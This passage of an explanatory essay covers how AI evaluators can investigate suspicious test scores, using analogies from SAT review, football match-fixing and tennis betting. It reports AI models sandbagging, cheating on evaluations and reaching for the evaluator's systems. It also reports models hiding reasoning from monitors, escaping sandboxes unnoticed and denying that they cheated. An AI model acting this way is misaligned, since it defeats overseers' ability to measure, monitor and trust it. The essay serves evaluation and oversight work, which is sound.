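If two tests each flag 1% of honest results and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 in 10,000 honest results. But two tests that use the same answers rarely have independent errors. For example, a model that is unusually weak at easy arithmetic will get a poor l_z and make many Guttman errors.

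Suppose the second test also flags half the honest results that the first test flags. Then both tests flag about 20 of the 3,990 honest results. If they also both flag 7 of the 10 shaded results, a double flag is correct only 26% of the time, compared with about 95% if the tests' errors were independent.

An evaluator can measure the overlap by running both tests on models that are probably honest. Jacob and Levitt similarly checked in Chicago that large score swings and suspicious answer patterns were almost unrelated in ordinary classes. Evidence from outside the answers, such as an access log showing that a model opened the answer key, is usually better because an odd mix of skills would not produce it.

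### How exam boards treat a flag

Guidance for testing programmes generally warns against finding misconduct on statistics alone. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three American professional associations, also call for a programme that withholds or cancels a candidate's score to explain what type of evidence it is using and give the candidate a timely chance to respond.

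Exam boards can cancel a score without proving that anybody cheated. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which administered the SAT college entrance exam, reserved the right to cancel any score whose validity it had reason to question. Questioning a score's validity requires less proof than accusing the candidate of cheating.

A review can give the person flagged several ways to respond, as it did for Brian Dalton, a New York high-school student. In 1991 Dalton's combined SAT score rose by 410 points in six months. ETS automatically reviewed rises of more than 350 points, and its handwriting examiners concluded that different people had filled in the two answer sheets. ETS offered Dalton options including a free retest, a refund in return for cancelling the score, arbitration, and the chance to submit more information.

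Dalton submitted medical evidence that he had glandular fever when he took the first test, results from a preparation course, and statements from people who remembered seeing him at the second test. In 1995 New York's highest court ruled that ETS had broken its contract by failing to consider this material in good faith. The court ordered ETS to consider the evidence properly, but did not order it to release the score.

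An AI evaluator can make the same distinction. "We do not rely on this score" is a much weaker claim than "the developer trained on the test" or "the model failed on purpose", and it is often enough to make the decision.

### The Skënderbeu case

Sports bodies sometimes have to decide whether someone is guilty. The fullest test of statistical evidence in football concerned Skënderbeu, an Albanian club that had played in European competitions. Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) explains that UEFA's Betting Fraud Detection System had covered all UEFA matches and each member country's top two divisions and cup since 2009. The system had produced reports of suspicious betting on more than 50 of the club's matches.

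UEFA first acted in 2016, when it excluded Skënderbeu from European competition for a season as an administrative measure to protect the competition. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which upheld the exclusion. CAS judges match-fixing cases by a standard called comfortable satisfaction, which is higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel treated the betting reports as valuable evidence but said that other evidence had to support them before it could conclude that a match was fixed.

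The disciplinary stage came later, in March 2018, when UEFA banned the club for ten years and fined it €1 million. UEFA's appeals body confirmed the decision the following month. The club appealed again, and according to CAS, a panel heard the case in April 2019 and found against the club to the panel's comfortable satisfaction. AP's *Court upholds Albanian club's 10-year UEFA ban for fixing* reports that the investigation also implicated the club's president and a former Albanian finance minister, and that UEFA staff had received death threats.

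Skënderbeu then challenged the CAS award before the Swiss Federal Tribunal, which upheld it in March 2020. According to UEFA, the dispute covered the two-stage procedure, the reliability of the detection system and the rules for punishing clubs. UEFA describes the ruling as confirmation that the detection system is "credible and reliable". Football Legal reports only that the application failed because the club could not show that CAS had violated its procedural rights. The tribunal does not normally reassess the evidence when it reviews CAS awards, so its ruling adds less to the scientific case for the system than UEFA's statement suggests.

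The club did win one related case. CAS set aside the Albanian football association's own sanctions because the association lacked a proper legal basis for them. The panel stressed that it did not consider the evidence unreliable. The association also needed a rule that allowed it to act on that evidence, and AI evaluators will face the same problem if no agreement sets out what happens after a flag.

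### Fifteen tennis players

In January 2016 BuzzFeed News and the BBC published an investigation of match-fixing in professional tennis. BuzzFeed's article, *The Tennis Racket*, analyzed 26,000 matches and identified those where betting moved a player's implied chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points before play began. It then used the opening odds to calculate how often each player would be expected to lose those matches.

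Fifteen players lost these matches unusually often. For four of them, the chance of losing so many was below one in 1,000. BuzzFeed did not name the players, because nobody could prove a link to match-fixing without phone, bank and computer records. But outsiders soon identified them from the data and code BuzzFeed had published.

Critics objected that injuries and other innocent causes produce the same pattern. Suppose the opening odds give a player a 60% chance of winning, but then bettors learn about a sore shoulder and the chance drops to 30%. Over 20 such matches, a player who tries to win every one will win about 6 instead of the expected 12. If the opening odds were right, a record that bad would have a chance of about one in 150.

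The Tennis Integrity Unit, which investigated corruption in the sport at the time, made the same point about betting alerts in general. Its list of innocent explanations included bookmakers' mistakes in setting odds, well-informed betting, fatigue, playing conditions and personal circumstances. A stricter threshold protects players from being flagged by chance, but it would not have solved this problem, because a player with a recurring injury will look more suspicious with every match added to the data.

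### Innocent causes in AI evaluations

A suspiciously low AI score can also have an innocent cause, like the sore shoulder. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly, but the marking program reads an answer only if it appears on a separate line, and 30% of the model's replies put it in a sentence. The recorded score will be about 60%, well below the forecast, and repeating the test 100 times will only make the gap look more certain.

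| Flag | Innocent causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Score far below the forecast | Refusals, broken tools, answers that the marking program cannot read or that a length limit cuts off | The model's full replies to a sample of missed questions |
| Score far above the forecast | A real advance, more computing time per question, lenient marking | Related benchmarks and fresh questions |
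| Large drop on new questions | New questions that are harder or less clear | How people and older models do on both sets |
| Close match with a reference solution | Only one natural way to solve the problem | Solutions by programmers who have not seen the reference |
| Unusual pattern of right and wrong answers | Uneven skills, wrong answer keys | The answer key, then similar models |
| Change since an earlier test | New serving software, meaning the programs that run the model for its users | The same questions on the old and new versions |
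| Scores that hardly vary | Settings that make the model repeat its most probable answer | The settings, and which questions it misses each time |

A model may have misbehaved even when the test was faulty. AISI describes a computer-security evaluation that staff had accidentally misconfigured, which made the task impossible, so a score of zero would not have measured the model's ability. But the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. An evaluator would have to discard the score but still investigate the behaviour.

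### Evidence from outside the scores

Written reasoning gave the clearest evidence of motive in the o3 and Mythos Preview cases, but it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

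These experiments gave the models explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Still, choosing which six questions to miss is probably easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A written plan to fail is still strong evidence, but an evaluator can now conclude much less from the absence of one.

Records of a model's actions are harder for it to falsify, but someone has to interpret them. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The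 monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

An investigator with a flag is in a better position than that monitor, because they know which run to examine and can spend days on it. But the log must be complete, and the model must not have been able to edit it.

Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, can also help. Anthropic found that activity associated with avoiding suspicion rose while Mythos Preview widened its confidence interval. But in the auditing game, probes of these activations also reacted to harmless oddities, so an investigator needs to know how often a probe gives a high reading for honest models on the same kind of task.

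Searching the training data can show whether a model could have memorised a benchmark, although finding no copy is weaker evidence than finding one. The investigator would still need to test the model on new questions to estimate how much memorisation had raised its score.

Asking the model whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. Constantin reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating would not admit it. Evaluators should give a denial very little weight and look for supporting evidence if the model confesses.

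### Who could investigate

Most of this evidence belongs to the developer, which has an interest in the outcome. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. That assessment was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but redactions could also prevent readers from checking the evidence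 behind METR's conclusions about a disputed test score.

The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the projects would give investigators much of what they need to follow up a flag. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months on questions including whether training encourages models to undermine oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Those transcripts might show whether staff stopped trying to raise a score once it neared a threshold.

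Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI turned down. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. It also quotes a condition in Apollo's agreement that would matter in a misconduct case. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

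Skënderbeu could take its case to CAS, a court outside UEFA, but neither company has anything like that. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the executives but still part of the same organisation.

### A decision procedure

How much proof an evaluator needs depends on what the evaluator plans to do. If F is the cost of acting against an honest result and M is the cost of ignoring a shaded one, acting is worthwhile when

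probability of shading > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a shaded result is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary rerun, the evaluator should rerun the test whenever the probability of shading is above 5%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as letting a guilty developer go, the probability of guilt should be above 90% before the evaluator makes an accusation. The flag from the start of this section, with a probability of one in six, would therefore justify a rerun but not an accusation.

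An evaluator with a suspicious result can proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down which statistics you will use, their thresholds and the number of results you will check.
2. After a flag, calculate the probability of shading under several plausible base rates.
3. Read the model's full replies, check the answer key and the tools, and repeat the run with the same software.
4. Collect evidence that does not depend on the same answers, such as fresh questions, a moved threshold, access logs or training records.
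5. Show the developer the evidence and consider its explanation before publishing.
6. If doubt remains, stop relying on the score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, assume that the model can do at least as well as its best credible result.
7. Allege misconduct only if independent evidence supports the flag and the innocent explanations have failed. Say whether the evidence points to the model or the developer, and what you were not allowed to see.
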